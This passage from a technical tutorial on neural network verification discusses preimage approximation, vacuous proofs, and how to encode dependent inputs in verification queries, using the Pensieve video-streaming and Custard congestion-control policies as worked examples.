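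A tipping point can show whether an ad hoc constant matters. If a property holds up to a latency ratio of 1.3, choosing 1.01 over a nearby value doesn't affect the result. If the property stops holding at 1.012, the proof depends on an arbitrary number. But the tipping point describes the network and can't define "excellent". Setting the range just below it guarantees a proof, though the proof may not cover the conditions that the requirement was about.

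### Working backwards from the output

Instead of testing one guess after another by bisection, we can work backward from a set of outputs and compute its preimage, the set of inputs that lead to it. For the toy network with x₁ = 1 and x₂ between −2 and 0, the preimage of "y is zero or less" is the interval of x₂ from −0.75 to 0. Any range that avoids this interval is safe, so one computation is enough to check ranges of any width.

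*A Symbolic Neural Network Representation* (2019) calls any set of inputs that the network maps into the desired outputs a precondition. The largest such set is the weakest precondition, and the empty set is always a precondition but a useless one. Finding the largest set exactly is infeasible for most networks. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) notes that computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical puzzle. An ordinary query only has to find one solution.

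Practical methods therefore approximate. They can compute a region that contains all the bad inputs and perhaps some good ones, so that everything outside it is safe, or a region that contains only good inputs but misses some, so that everything inside it is safe. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) computes regions of both kinds within a bounded box by enclosing the network's output between two linear functions of the input.

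*Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) turns the second kind of region into ranges. The method starts from one input and records which ReLUs are active. It then drops conditions on individual ReLUs as long as the remaining ones still guarantee the wanted output. Each remaining condition is a linear constraint on the inputs, so a linear program with two variables per input, its lowest and highest values, can fit a box inside them. Every input within the resulting ranges is therefore already proven to produce the wanted output.

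*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) presents INVPROP, an algorithm that computes the first kind. For a given direction, such as decreasing x₂, it computes a limit that no bad input can pass. In the toy network, the exact limit is −0.75. A looser limit such as −0.9 would still be correct, and would prove that every input with x₂ below −0.9 is safe. Limits in two directions per input variable give a box around the bad inputs, and limits in more directions cut off its corners.

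Ordinary bound propagation does badly at this task because it starts from the input ranges. Here those are the full legal ranges, so the resulting bounds on the hidden units are nearly useless. INVPROP also uses the output constraint to tighten these bounds, and it goes over the layers repeatedly because a better bound in one layer can improve the others.

Kotha and colleagues used INVPROP to find which inputs a small classifier treats as familiar. The classifier had an extra output for inputs unlike its training data. With limits in 40 directions, INVPROP took under four seconds and returned a region 4.39 times as large as the true one, whose size they estimated by sampling. Solving for each limit exactly took 26 minutes and still gave a region 1.47 times the true size, because the true region has dents that no convex shape can follow. Splitting the input space into four quadrants and running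 INVPROP on each separately reduced the ratio to 1.14 and took 12 seconds.

They expect the method to work best with boxes when there are many inputs. Aurora has 30, so more elaborate shapes would take a lot of computation. But a box can be uninformative. If Aurora has bad inputs near both ends of every range, the smallest box around them is the whole input space, so the box can't show that any inputs are safe.

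### The same search inside the verifier

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, use the same kind of search to find a different boundary, one inside branch and bound. Their method does not change the user's ranges. Fixing a ReLU usually improves the bound, and ordinary branch and bound tests the subproblem after every split until it finds a proof. Ren and colleagues instead fix several ReLUs at once, in steps that double in size. Once they have fixed enough for a proof, they bisect back to the first split that suffices. A second version predicts that point from how quickly the bound is improving.

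On 500 image-classification problems, the version with prediction cut the average time by 17 to 29% compared with α,β-CROWN, and the doubling version cut it by about 4%. In its worst case, the version with prediction was 16.7% slower. Doubling would also suit a search over input ranges when an input, such as Aurora's sending ratio, has no legal maximum. The search would double the endpoint until the answer becomes SAT, then bisect.

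Ren and colleagues also found that the bound doesn't always improve when the subproblem shrinks. On one of their five networks, it improved at every step on only 72% of the paths, compared with more than 97% on the other four. The subset rule still holds because it concerns true answers, but α,β-CROWN computes a new approximation for each subproblem, and the new one is sometimes worse. So an incomplete verifier may prove a property on a wide range and return "unknown" on a narrower one inside it, even though the proof on the wide range covers both.

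### Ranges that are too narrow

If the ranges are narrow, even a correct proof may cover almost none of the inputs that occur in practice. Aurora's "excellent" set requires a sending ratio of exactly 1, which means that no packets were lost in ten steps. Suppose a good connection loses one packet in a thousand at random and the sender transmits 100 packets per step. The chance that all 1,000 packets in a history arrive is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so nearly two thirds of the histories on this connection fall outside the set.

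Properties centred on data points have the same weakness. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) points out that small neighbourhoods around reference images are too restrictive to cover unseen images from the same source. It instead defines regions according to which ReLUs are active. Such a region can contain many different images of one class, although nobody could write it down by hand.

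Other researchers generate the property automatically. *AutoSpec* (2024) derives specifications from data, and *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (2024) derives them from reference algorithms that already perform the network's task. This replaces guesswork about the constants, but the specifications miss whatever the data or reference algorithms leave out.

### Ranges that leave no input at all

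An UNSAT answer is vacuous if it comes only from contradictory constraints in P. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) defines a property as an implication from the input specification to the output specification, which is trivially true when no input satisfies the input specification.

A swapped pair of limits is enough to rule out every input. That mistake is easy to spot, but conflicts between constraints are harder to see. For example, the toy network might have x₁ between 1 and 2, x₂ between −0.5 and 0, and the constraint x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ −1. Each condition looks reasonable, but x₁ + 2x₂ is at least 0 in this box, so no input satisfies all three.

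Hardware engineers have long known about vacuous passes. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) quotes Beer and colleagues, who found that typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that a vacuous pass always indicates a real problem in the design, the specification or the environment. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), commercial model checkers, which verify such designs, now test for vacuity as a standard step.

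For a neural network, the basic test is to run the query again without Q, so that the verifier looks for any input that satisfies P. If the result is UNSAT, no input satisfies P and the earlier proof is worthless. If the result is SAT, the verifier also returns an example input, which is worth converting back to physical units because a wrong unit or reversed sign is often obvious there. If P consists only of ranges and linear constraints joined by "and", an ordinary linear solver can run this test almost instantly.

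An input that satisfies P may never occur. *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking* defines the second of Aurora's statistics as packets acknowledged divided by packets sent, the inverse of the ratio that Eliyahu and colleagues used. On that scale the value never exceeds 1, so no traffic can satisfy "at least 2". If the query also includes the legal range, P is empty and the first test exposes the mistake. Otherwise, the verifier searches a region of impossible inputs.

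Recorded data can show whether the ranges are too narrow. An engineer can convert logs from real or simulated connections exactly as the network's own code does, then count the rows that satisfy P. If none do, checking the constraints one at a time shows which one excludes the data. To measure narrowness, the engineer can also count how many of the rows they consider excellent are excluded by P. Finding no rows that satisfy P does not always mean P is wrong, since some of the situations most worth verifying, such as two aircraft about to collide, rarely appear in logs. In that case, the rows have to come from simulated encounters.

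## What happens when inputs that depend on each other are bounded separately?

A box can contain inputs that never occur, even when each of its ranges is sensible on its own. For example, a video player may measure a speed of 8 megabits per second, and a download may take four seconds, but both can't be true of an 8-megabit file, which arrives in one second at that speed. Kazak and colleagues encountered this problem when they verified Pensieve, a reinforcement-learning policy that chooses the quality of streamed video.

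### A video streamer with 25 inputs

*Neural Adaptive Video Streaming with Pensieve* (Mao, Netravali and Alizadeh, 2017) introduced the Pensieve policy for streaming videos that a server stores in chunks of about four seconds. The paper's test video offers each chunk at six bitrates, from 300 to 4,300 kilobits per second. A higher bitrate gives a better picture but a larger file. After each download, Pensieve picks the bitrate of the next chunk. If it picks too high a bitrate, the viewer reaches the end of the buffer (the video downloaded but not yet watched) and playback freezes.

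Kazak and colleagues chose two situations in which the right decision is obvious. They call the highest quality HD and the lowest SD:

- **Property A:** only one chunk is left, the buffer is quite full, and all recent chunks arrived in HD in under four seconds each. Pensieve should choose HD.
- **Property B:** the buffer holds less than four seconds of video, and all recent chunks were in SD and still took more than four seconds each. Pensieve should choose SD.

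The network has 25 inputs, which the queries treated as follows:

| Input | Number | Property A | Property B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the last chunk | 1 | fixed at HD | fixed at SD |
| Chunks left | 1 | fixed at one | fixed, value not stated |
| Buffer | 1 | bounded, above X% full | bounded, below 4 seconds |
| Download times of the last eight chunks | 8 | under 4 seconds each | over 4 seconds each |
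| Throughputs of the last eight chunks | 8 | see below | see below |
| Sizes of the next chunk at each quality | 6 | not stated | not stated |

Kazak and colleagues don't give the value of X. The first three rows fix or bound each input as usual, but the two histories are harder. Throughput is the average speed of a download, so throughput multiplied by download time must equal the size of the chunk. This constraint multiplies two variables, but Marabou accepts only linear constraints.

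Leaving the constraint out would change what property A means. Pensieve has an input for the quality of the last chunk but none for the seven before it, so those can be identified as HD only by their size, which is throughput multiplied by download time. A four-second HD chunk at 4,300 kilobits per second is about 17.2 megabits. A query that limited each download time to four seconds but left the throughputs free would admit a history of eight one-second downloads at 0.3 megabits per second. Each chunk would then be 0.3 megabits, a quarter of the nominal size of even an SD chunk. Choosing SD after measuring such low speeds is sensible, but the verifier would report it as a violation of property A.

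### The 160 queries

Kazak and colleagues worked around the missing constraint by running 160 queries for each property. Each query fixed the download times and limited the throughputs to a range realistic for those times. For example, an HD chunk of 17.2 megabits that arrives in two seconds has a throughput of 8.6 megabits per second, so a suitable range might be 8 to 9.

A query took 40 seconds on average, and the full set of 160 took about 100 minutes per property. The DeepRM queries had taken a few seconds, but Eliyahu and colleagues list DeepRM at 20 neurons and Pensieve at 384. The verifier found violations of both properties. In 55 of the counterexamples to property A, Pensieve chose SD, the worst answer. Each query returns at most one counterexample, so at least 55 of the 160 queries for property A must have been SAT.

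Kazak and colleagues set up these checks as short sequences of states, but Eliyahu and colleagues later noted that checking sequences this short amounts to ordinary verification of a single call to the network.

The 160 queries cover few of the possible histories. Even if each of the eight download times could take only two values, there would be 2⁸ = 256 combinations. The queries may also cover fewer than 160 histories. Property A fails if any of the five lower qualities scores at least as high as HD, and Marabou would check this with five queries per history. If the total of 160 counts each of those five separately, the queries cover only 32 histories.

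The training data may explain why property A failed. Mao and colleagues kept only network recordings with an average throughput below 6 megabits per second, to avoid cases where the highest quality is always the best choice. An HD chunk needs more than 4.3 megabits per second to arrive in under four seconds, and 8.6 to arrive in two. Kazak and colleagues checked the released network, which was therefore probably trained on few histories like those in property A. Many home connections are faster than 6 megabits per second, so the weakness is probably real even if some of the counterexamples could not occur.

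### The same problem with two inputs

A smaller example shows how useful such answers are. Suppose a network takes two inputs, the download time d and the throughput r for a chunk of exactly 8 megabits, and outputs their sum, r + d. The download time is between 1 and 4 seconds, and the throughput is between 2 and 8 megabits per second. The realistic inputs lie on the curve r·d = 8, which runs from (d, r) = (1, 8) to (4, 2).

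The first requirement is r + d ≤ 10. On the curve, the sum is d + 8/d, which reaches its maximum at one end of the range. It equals 9 at d = 1 and 6 at d = 4, so the requirement holds for every realistic input. But the box also contains the point d = 4, r = 8, where the sum is 12. The verifier therefore correctly returns SAT, even though a chunk that took four seconds at 8 megabits per second would be 32 megabits rather than 8.

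Most points in this box are impossible. Even if we accept any product within 5% of 8, only about 6% of the box qualifies. With eight such pairs, as in Pensieve's histories, that share is less than one part in five billion. A verifier doesn't pick points at random, but its method can make matters worse. Many verifiers bound the output with a linear function of the inputs, which always reaches its minimum over a box at a corner. Two of the four corners, (1, 8) and (4, 2), lie on the curve, while the other two have products of 32 and 2. With eight pairs, only one corner in 256 has every pair on its curve.

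The second requirement is r + d ≥ 5.8. This time we avoid impossible inputs by checking only points on the curve, at d = 1, 2 and 4. The sums are 9, 6 and 6, so all three pass. But the lowest sum on the curve is 2√8, or about 5.66, at d ≈ 2.83. The requirement fails for all download times between about 2.26 and 3.54 seconds, an interval that covers more than 40% of the permitted range but contains none of the three points we checked.

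### What each answer proves

What an answer proves depends on how the described set overlaps the realistic set:

| The described set | UNSAT proves | SAT proves |
|---|---|---|
| contains the realistic set | the requirement holds for every realistic input | nothing until someone checks the counterexample |
| lies inside the realistic set | the requirement holds for the realistic inputs included | the requirement fails |
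| only partly overlaps the realistic set | the requirement holds for the realistic inputs included | nothing until someone checks the counterexample |

The box in the example is an over-approximation, and the three sampled points are an under-approximation. An over-approximation is the better choice for a proof. Eliyahu and colleagues use one when they can't state exactly which input may follow which. They allow too many successors rather than too few, so that an UNSAT answer remains valid. Amir and colleagues built a similar idea into whiRL 2.0, which lets the user mark inputs to be treated loosely. The tool accepts an UNSAT answer to the loose query, but runs the original query if the loose one returns a spurious counterexample.

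A set that only partly overlaps the realistic set can raise false alarms and also miss real violations. Suppose we fix d at 1, 2 and 4 again, but allow r to deviate by 25% from its true value. At d = 2, r can then be anything from 3 to 5. The point (2, 3) violates r + d ≥ 5.8, but it is not a possible input because its product is 6 instead of 8. The only possible input with d = 2 is (2, 4), which meets the requirement. If we reduce the margin to 2.5%, the lowest sum in the three sets is 5.9, so all three queries are UNSAT. This removes the false alarm, but the queries still miss the real violation near d = 2.83.

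Pensieve's queries are of this kind. Download times vary continuously, but the queries sample at most 160 histories, so a property would remain unproven even if all 160 of its queries came back UNSAT. For a chunk of known size, a fixed download time leaves only one possible throughput, so a range around that value also includes impossible histories. Some width is justified because chunk sizes vary with the encoding even at the same quality, as Mao and colleagues point out. Kazak and colleagues don't report how wide their ranges were, so it is unclear how much of each range is realistic.

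Dividing the download times into intervals instead of sampling them would have closed the gaps. In the example, two boxes contain the whole curve, one with d from 1 to 2 and r from 4 to 8, and the other with d from 2 to 4 and r from 2 to 4. The largest sum is 10 in the first box and 8 in the second, so two UNSAT answers prove that r + d ≤ 10. For Pensieve, two intervals for each of the eight download times would take 256 boxes per property. Each query would also be harder, because it would no longer fix the download times.

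Dependent inputs also complicate properties that compare two inputs. Ladner and colleagues describe five networks for choosing video bitrates in the 2026 competition. One of the properties is monotonicity, which requires the larger of two inputs to produce the larger output. Suppose the comparison raises throughput from 4 to 5 megabits per second and leaves the download time at two seconds. The implied chunk size then grows from 8 to 10 megabits. If all chunks have the same size, at least one of these inputs is impossible, because download time has to fall as throughput rises. Neither of two possible inputs can then be larger in both throughput and download time.

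### Checking whether a counterexample can occur

A solver may be unable to use a product of two variables as a constraint, but anyone can multiply two known numbers. A Pensieve counterexample can therefore be checked in three steps:

1. Convert the inputs back to physical units.
2. For each of the eight past chunks, multiply throughput by download time and compare the result with the sizes that chunks of that quality can have.
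3. Check any other relations between the inputs, such as the one between the buffer and the download times.

If the throughputs and download times in a counterexample don't multiply to the sizes, we can repair it by keeping the times, setting each throughput to size divided by time, and running the network again. As with DeepRM's shades, the failure is real if the network still makes the bad decision and the repaired input satisfies the other relations. If the bad decision disappears, we still don't know whether a real failure exists. In the small example, repairing (4, 8) gives (4, 2), whose sum of 6 meets the requirement. Keeping the throughput instead of the time gives (1, 8), which also meets it.

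The third step casts doubt on property B. In the simulator that Mao and colleagues used for training, each download drains the buffer for as long as it takes, then adds the new chunk's four seconds of video. Pensieve makes its next decision after that, so the buffer always holds at least four seconds, whereas property B requires less. The simulator therefore cannot produce any situation in property B, except perhaps a buffer of exactly four seconds if the query allowed it, and the counterexample may be spurious whatever its throughputs are. A real player might report slightly less than four seconds if some video plays before it sends the request. When Eliyahu and colleagues returned to Pensieve to check whole videos, they set the buffer in their poor-network property to exactly four seconds, a value the simulator can produce.

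The simulator can also provide a more thorough check. It calculates download times from chunk sizes and a recording of network speeds, so its histories obey all of these relations. An engineer can write a recording with the counterexample's throughputs, simulate the downloads, and see whether Pensieve makes the same bad decision. If it does, the engineer has a sequence of events that leads to that decision. This takes little time, since the simulator gets through 100 hours of video downloads in ten minutes.

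Research on verification algorithms also uses "spurious counterexample" in another sense. In *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026), it means the input at which the verifier's approximation of the network comes closest to a violation or exceeds the limit by the most. The real network may behave correctly there, and running it on that input shows whether it does. A complete verifier eliminates these spurious counterexamples itself. It can't eliminate (4, 8), because the network's output there really is 12. Recognizing that this input is impossible requires knowing that r·d must equal 8.

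### Excluding impossible inputs one at a time

Excluding the counterexample (4, 8) and running the query again does not solve the problem, because the verifier can then return (4, 7.999), then (4, 7.998), and so on. The points in the box with r + d > 10 form a triangle, and removing any finite number of them leaves infinitely many.

Removing a small square around each counterexample eventually works in this example. The triangle has an area of 2, so it takes at least 200 squares with sides of 0.1. Pensieve's two histories have 16 dimensions, however, and a cube whose sides are a tenth of each range covers only one part in 10¹⁶ of the box. Each exclusion also makes the query harder, because a point outside a square can be to its left, to its right, above it or below it, which adds four cases joined by "or". A square that touches the curve also removes realistic inputs.

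It is more efficient to find the relation that the counterexample breaks. The product at (4, 8) is too large, and one linear constraint that holds along the whole curve can remove the entire triangle. Verifiers can apply the same principle to their own approximations. *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) mentions work on counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), which uses spurious counterexamples to decide where to make the approximation more precise.

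### How often are counterexamples impossible?

The closest measurements come from research on attacks against systems that detect malicious network traffic. Attack algorithms alter the numbers that describe a connection until the classifier misclassifies it. *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested whether the altered records still obeyed the rules of the domain and found that up to 80.3% did not, depending on the attack method. The share was lowest for the C&W attack, which looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

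Dependent inputs are one cause. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that some of the numbers describing a connection follow directly from others. For example, the packet count limits the bytes per packet. This is the same kind of relation as Pensieve's, because the packet count times the average bytes per packet must equal the total bytes. The five attacks in the study ignore such rules. The paper suggests moving each altered record to a valid one, much like the repair of (4, 8) above.

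Nassiri et al. (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also altered traffic records without enforcing the rules of network protocols. They treat the resulting errors as weaknesses of the model and don't claim that an attacker could produce traffic to match every altered record. Similarly, a verifier's counterexample may be an input that can't occur in practice, unless someone has checked that it can.

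The 80.3% figure doesn't apply to verifiers, however. These attacks start from a real record and usually keep the changes small, which helps keep the result plausible. A verifier has no such starting point and may return any input that satisfies P and Q. The share of impossible counterexamples could therefore be higher on a wide box, though it would be zero on a precisely described set. Kazak and colleagues don't report how many of their Pensieve counterexamples have the right products.

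### Choosing inputs that are easier to verify

Kazak and colleagues advise designers to avoid tightly coupled inputs, which they equate with redundant ones, and to prefer continuous inputs to discrete ones. Both recommendations reflect the limits of verification tools. Eliyahu and colleagues repeat the advice about coupled inputs and give Pensieve's throughputs and download times as their example.

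Following the advice would deprive the network of information, because Pensieve's histories of throughput and download time are not really redundant. Any two of a chunk's size, download time and throughput determine the third, but the sizes of past chunks are not among the inputs, so the network can't work out one history from the other. A throughput of 4 megabits per second could come from an SD chunk of 1.2 megabits that arrived in 0.3 seconds, or from an HD chunk of 17.2 megabits that took 4.3 seconds. The longer download is better evidence of what the connection can sustain.

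Mao and colleagues observed that, on a connection with a capacity of 6 megabits per second, small chunks reached lower speeds than large ones because the connection restarted slowly after each idle period. A network that receives only the throughput can't distinguish a slow connection from a small chunk. This might matter little for Pensieve itself, which may never have learned to make the distinction because the simulator it was trained in leaves out these slow restarts.

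Another option is to replace the throughputs with the sizes of past chunks. Sizes and download times together contain the same information, and a chunk of a given size can take almost any time to arrive, so a box can describe "eight HD chunks, each in under four seconds" quite accurately. But the network would have to compute throughput, and a ReLU network can only approximate division. Requirements about throughput would also be harder to write, because "at least 5 megabits per second" would now relate two inputs. For a fixed threshold, this relation is still linear, since the size in megabits must be at least five times the download time in seconds.

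Either change requires training a new network, and proofs about the new network don't apply to the original. Neither Kazak and colleagues nor Eliyahu and colleagues report training a version of Pensieve without the coupled inputs, so they don't show how much removing those inputs would reduce video quality.

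## Which relations between inputs can be written into a query?

A relation between inputs can be added to P as a separate constraint. The verifier then excludes every input that violates it, and the network does not need retraining. How much work this takes depends on the relation. The linear constraints that Marabou accepted in 2019 could not express the products in Pensieve's input relations, but they were enough for the third system that Kazak and colleagues examined.

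### Linear equalities: a congestion controller

Kazak and colleagues also verified Custard, a reinforcement-learning policy for congestion control. The paper they cite for Custard is the 2018 paper that introduced Aurora, so Custard is probably an earlier version of Aurora. The network receives a history of throughputs, loss rates, changes in latency, sending rates and rewards, and its output changes the sending rate.

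The researchers asked whether Custard, as the only sender on a link, could get stuck at a rate far below the link's capacity. This happens if some history makes Custard keep its rate and the next history is identical, because it then repeats the decision forever. They described such a history with the following constraints:

- All past values of a statistic are equal.
- The sending rate equals the received rate.
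- The loss rate is 0.
- The reward is the value that follows from the latency and the received rate.

The latency could be anywhere from 0 to 100 milliseconds, and the rate anywhere from 0 to a fixed maximum. Kazak and colleagues don't give the formula for the reward, but it must have been a weighted sum here, because that was the only kind of formula Marabou accepted.

A box gives each input its own range, so it cannot keep the sending and received rates equal while letting them vary. It would include a sender that transmits 100 megabits per second while only 5 arrive, with no loss. Fixing both rates at 50 excludes that case but covers only one rate. If the query includes the equalities between inputs, the rate and the latency determine every input, however long the history is.

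Marabou found no stuck state. Each query took about a minute, and the result stayed the same when the researchers let the sending and received rates differ slightly. Marabou didn't support the original network's hyperbolic tangent activations, so the proof, like those for Aurora, applies to a retrained ReLU version with similar rewards.

If the network has a single output and zero means "keep the rate", this proof also implies that the output is either positive for all permitted inputs or negative for all of them. The permitted rates and latencies form a rectangle, and the output changes continuously across it, so it can't change sign without passing through zero, which the proof rules out. Running the network once shows whether Custard always speeds up on a stable link without loss or always slows down, which is arguably worse than getting stuck. Kazak and colleagues don't report the sign.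 The proof also allows a positive output so small that the rate takes hours to recover, which a query for outputs between 0 and 0.01 would detect.

A verifier that accepts only boxes can still handle linear equalities, because we can use them to eliminate inputs. For Custard, we would build a network with two inputs, the rate and the latency, by putting a layer without activation functions in front of the original network. This layer copies the rate and latency to the matching inputs of the original network, inserts the zeros and computes the reward.

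Eliminating a variable can also make the proof easier. Suppose the toy network's inputs satisfy x₁ + 2x₂ = −1, with x₁ between 1 and 2. Then x₂ lies between −1.5 and −1, and interval arithmetic bounds the sum inside h₁, x₁ + 2x₂ + 1, between −1 and 1. The verifier may then have to split on this unit. If we substitute −1 − 2x₂ for x₁, the sum becomes exactly 0, so the verifier doesn't need to split.

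### Linear inequalities and distances

*Supporting Standardization of Neural Networks Verification with VNN-LIB and CoCoNet* (Demarchi, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023) gives an example property for a network that acts as an adaptive cruise control. The inputs are the car's own speed, from 0 to 50, the relative speed of the car in front, from −50 to 50, and the distance between them, from 0 to 150. The output is an acceleration.

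If relative speed means the front car's speed minus the car's own speed, adding the first two inputs gives the front car's speed. The box allows an own speed of 10 with a relative speed of −40, which would mean the front car is reversing at 30. The front car drives backwards in a quarter of the box. One linear inequality, "own speed plus relative speed is at least 0", excludes all these cases.

A polytope is a bounded set defined by finitely many linear inequalities. Many everyday relations can be written as such inequalities. For example, an average delay lies between the lowest and the highest delay, and the shares of a budget add up to at most 1. A near-equality needs two inequalities. "The sending rate s and the received rate r differ by at most δ" becomes s − r ≤ δ and r − s ≤ δ.

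A verifier built on linear programming, such as Marabou, adds each inequality as one more row in the system it already solves. Bound propagation can minimize a weighted sum over a box by choosing the better end of each input's range separately, but this doesn't work over a polytope, where the best value for one input depends on the others. A tool that ignores the inequality while computing bounds still gives correct UNSAT answers, but it will fail to prove some properties that it could have proved using the inequality.

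Limits on the distance from a reference point c vary in difficulty with the way we measure distance:

- If distance means the largest change in any one input, the set is a box.
- If it means the sum of all changes, the set is a polytope. Writing it out directly takes 2ⁿ inequalities for n inputs. With an extra variable tᵢ for each input, it takes only 2n + 1: tᵢ is at least xᵢ − cᵢ and at least cᵢ − xᵢ, and the tᵢ add up to at most ε.
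- If it means ordinary straight-line distance, the set is a ball and the constraint contains squares, so it is not linear. Flat faces can enclose the ball. A square around a circle has 27% more area than the circle, and a regular octagon has 5% more. In ten dimensions, however, the ball fills only about 0.25% of the smallest box around it.

### Alternatives, conditions and whole numbers

Linear constraints cannot express "or", but we can handle an "or" in P by running separate queries, as we do for Q. If P is "A or B", we run one query with A and another with B. It doesn't matter if the two cases overlap.

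An if-then condition is equivalent to an "or", since "if A, then B" means "not A, or B". Suppose the cruise control's sensor reports a distance of 150 when it detects no car, and the software then sets the relative speed to 0. The condition "if the distance is 150, the relative speed is 0" becomes two cases, one with a distance below 150 and one with a relative speed of 0.

A verifier may accept only "at most", so a distance "below 150" can't always be written exactly. If the query says "at most 150", the first case again includes the inputs we meant to exclude. Changing the limit to 149.9 leaves out real readings between 149.9 and 150. According to Ladner and colleagues, the parser of the early-stage tool Agate did not handle strict inequalities in the 2026 competition.

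The number of cases multiplies when several conditions apply at once. Ten independent conditions with two cases each produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, although many may be impossible because their cases contradict each other.

Limits on how many inputs may change are harder to encode. If at most three of Aurora's 30 inputs may deviate from their usual values, there are 4,060 ways to choose the three. One competition benchmark uses an image classifier with 150,528 input values, and some of its properties allow changes to only a single, randomly chosen pixel. Each proof covers only that pixel. Showing that no single value can change the classification would take one query per value.

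Some inputs take only whole numbers or one of a few values. In Pensieve, for example, the number of video chunks left is a whole number, and the quality of the last chunk is one of a few values. Kazak and colleagues fixed both inputs at specific values. Covering every combination requires a separate case for each, so a video with 50 chunks and six qualities needs 300 cases.

It is often faster to relax the condition first and let the number of chunks be any real number from 1 to 50. If the answer is UNSAT, we are done. If the verifier returns a counterexample with 7.3 chunks left, we use branch and bound again, this time on an input, by splitting the range into "at most 7" and "at least 8" and running the verifier on each part.

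Networks often receive a choice among several options as a group of inputs, exactly one of which is 1 while the others are 0. The linear constraints that each input lies between 0 and 1 and that the inputs add up to 1 are easy to write. But they also allow two inputs to be 0.5 each, so the requirement that every input be either 0 or 1 must again be split into cases or relaxed.

ReLUs can also force an input to be 0 or 1. The competition benchmark that translates logical puzzles into networks does this with a second output, which is positive whenever some input lies strictly between 0 and 1. The query requires this output to be at most 0. The benchmark uses two hidden units per variable for this purpose, and one construction that fits is

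b(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

For x between 0 and 1, b(x) is the distance from x to the nearer of 0 and 1. It is 0 at both ends and 0.5 in the middle. Adding up b(x) over all variables gives an output that is 0 only if every variable is 0 or 1.

The verifier still has to split cases, but the split now happens inside the network, where its usual methods for ReLUs apply. Enforcement may become looser, though, because the 2026 competition checks a counterexample's inputs exactly but awards full points if the outputs miss their constraints by up to 0.0001. With the construction above, an input of 0.00005 would pass as 0.

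### Enclosing a product

None of these methods expresses r·d = 8 exactly, where r is the throughput and d the download time of an 8-megabit chunk. The realistic inputs lie on a curve, and a finite set of linear constraints can only enclose it. With d between 1 and 4, two parallel lines do this:

8 − 2d ≤ r ≤ 10 − 2d

The upper line joins the ends of the curve, (1, 8) and (4, 2). Because r = 8/d bends upwards, every point between the ends lies below this line. The lower line has the same slope and touches the curve at (2, 4), and the rest of the curve lies above it.

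The requirement r + d ≤ 10, which failed on the box, now holds. We have r ≤ 10 − 2d, so r + d ≤ 10 − d, which is at most 9 because d is at least 1. The maximum on the curve is also 9, so no description of the inputs could prove a tighter bound. The impossible point (4, 8) is excluded, because at d = 4 the upper line allows only r = 2.

The band covers 28% of the box and still contains many impossible points. For example, the sum at (3, 2) is 5, but the true minimum is about 5.66, so a query for the requirement r + d ≥ 5.5 returns a spurious counterexample. Adding the inequality r + d ≥ 5.65 excludes this point. This inequality comes from the tangent to the curve at d ≈ 2.83, with the constant rounded down. The curve never falls below any of its tangents, so we can add as many of these inequalities as we like, joined by "and", without splitting anything.

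To tighten the upper bound, we have to divide the range of d into pieces and give each piece its own upper line. Adding more lines over the whole range doesn't help, because a line that joins two nearby points of the curve passes below the curve outside that stretch and would cut off realistic inputs. The band for the whole range has an area of 5. Two pieces that meet at d = 2 reduce the total area to about 1.25, and four reduce it to about 0.32, so each doubling of the number of pieces cuts the area to roughly a quarter.

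However, each combination of pieces is a separate case. For Pensieve's eight products, using two pieces per product gives 256 cases, as many as the boxes did, and using four gives 65,536. Even if each case took only 40 seconds, as the original queries did, checking all 65,536 would take a month.

Pensieve's ranges are much wider than those in the example. Property A sets no lower limit on download times, so we first have to pick a shortest time to keep 17.2 megabits divided by the download time from growing without limit. With 0.1 seconds, the throughput runs from 4.3 to 172 megabits per second. A single straight line as the upper bound allows 90 megabits per second for a two-second download, where the true value is 8.6. The curve is steep for short times, so the pieces should be short there and grow by a constant factor. If each piece ends at no more than twice its starting time, six pieces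 cover the range, and eight products give 6⁸, or about 1.7 million, cases.

Only a few of these cases may be needed in practice. One can begin with a single piece per product, check which product a counterexample violates most, and split only that product's range. Even a single piece per product covers every download time in the range, unlike the 160 queries that Kazak and colleagues ran.

When the chunk's size varies too, the relation is s = r·d with three unknowns. A standard recipe, the McCormick envelope, encloses such a product with four linear inequalities built from the ends of the ranges. For d between 1 and 4 and r between 2 and 8, they are

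s ≥ 2d + r − 2
s ≥ 8d + 4r − 32
s ≤ 8d + r − 8
s ≤ 2d + 4r − 8

Setting s to 8 turns the first two inequalities into the earlier upper line, r ≤ 10 − 2d. The last two become the tangents to the curve at its two ends. If chunks vary by 5%, we let s range from 7.6 to 8.4 and keep the same four inequalities.

### Computing dependent inputs inside the network

We can compute dependent inputs instead of constraining them. The verifier then searches over independent variables, and extra layers in front of the network compute the dependent inputs from them, as in the two-input version of Custard. For Pensieve, the independent variables would be each chunk's size and download time, and an added layer would divide size by download time to get the throughput. Throughput times download time would then equal chunk size at every point in a plain box over these variables.

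A ReLU network can't divide exactly, but it can follow the curve in straight pieces. For the 8-megabit chunk, the formula

p(d) = 8 − 4(d − 1) + 3·ReLU(d − 2)

joins (1, 8), (2, 4) and (4, 2) with two straight lines. It exceeds the true throughput by up to 0.69, so using p(d) alone would test slightly impossible inputs and miss the real ones. We therefore add an error variable e between −0.69 and 0 and feed the network p(d) + e, which covers the whole curve. Two pieces for each of the eight chunks now cost eight extra ReLUs in a single query instead of 256 separate queries, and the verifier splits a range only if it needs to.

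Extra layers can also be added after the network. Ladner and colleagues describe a benchmark for an aircraft taxiing controller in which the permitted output depends on the input. The competition's format could not express this, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the inputs to the output side, followed by a linear layer that computes the relation. The same method works for a relation between inputs alone. For example, a layer can compute x₁ + 2x₂ as an additional output, and Q can require that output to be at most −1.

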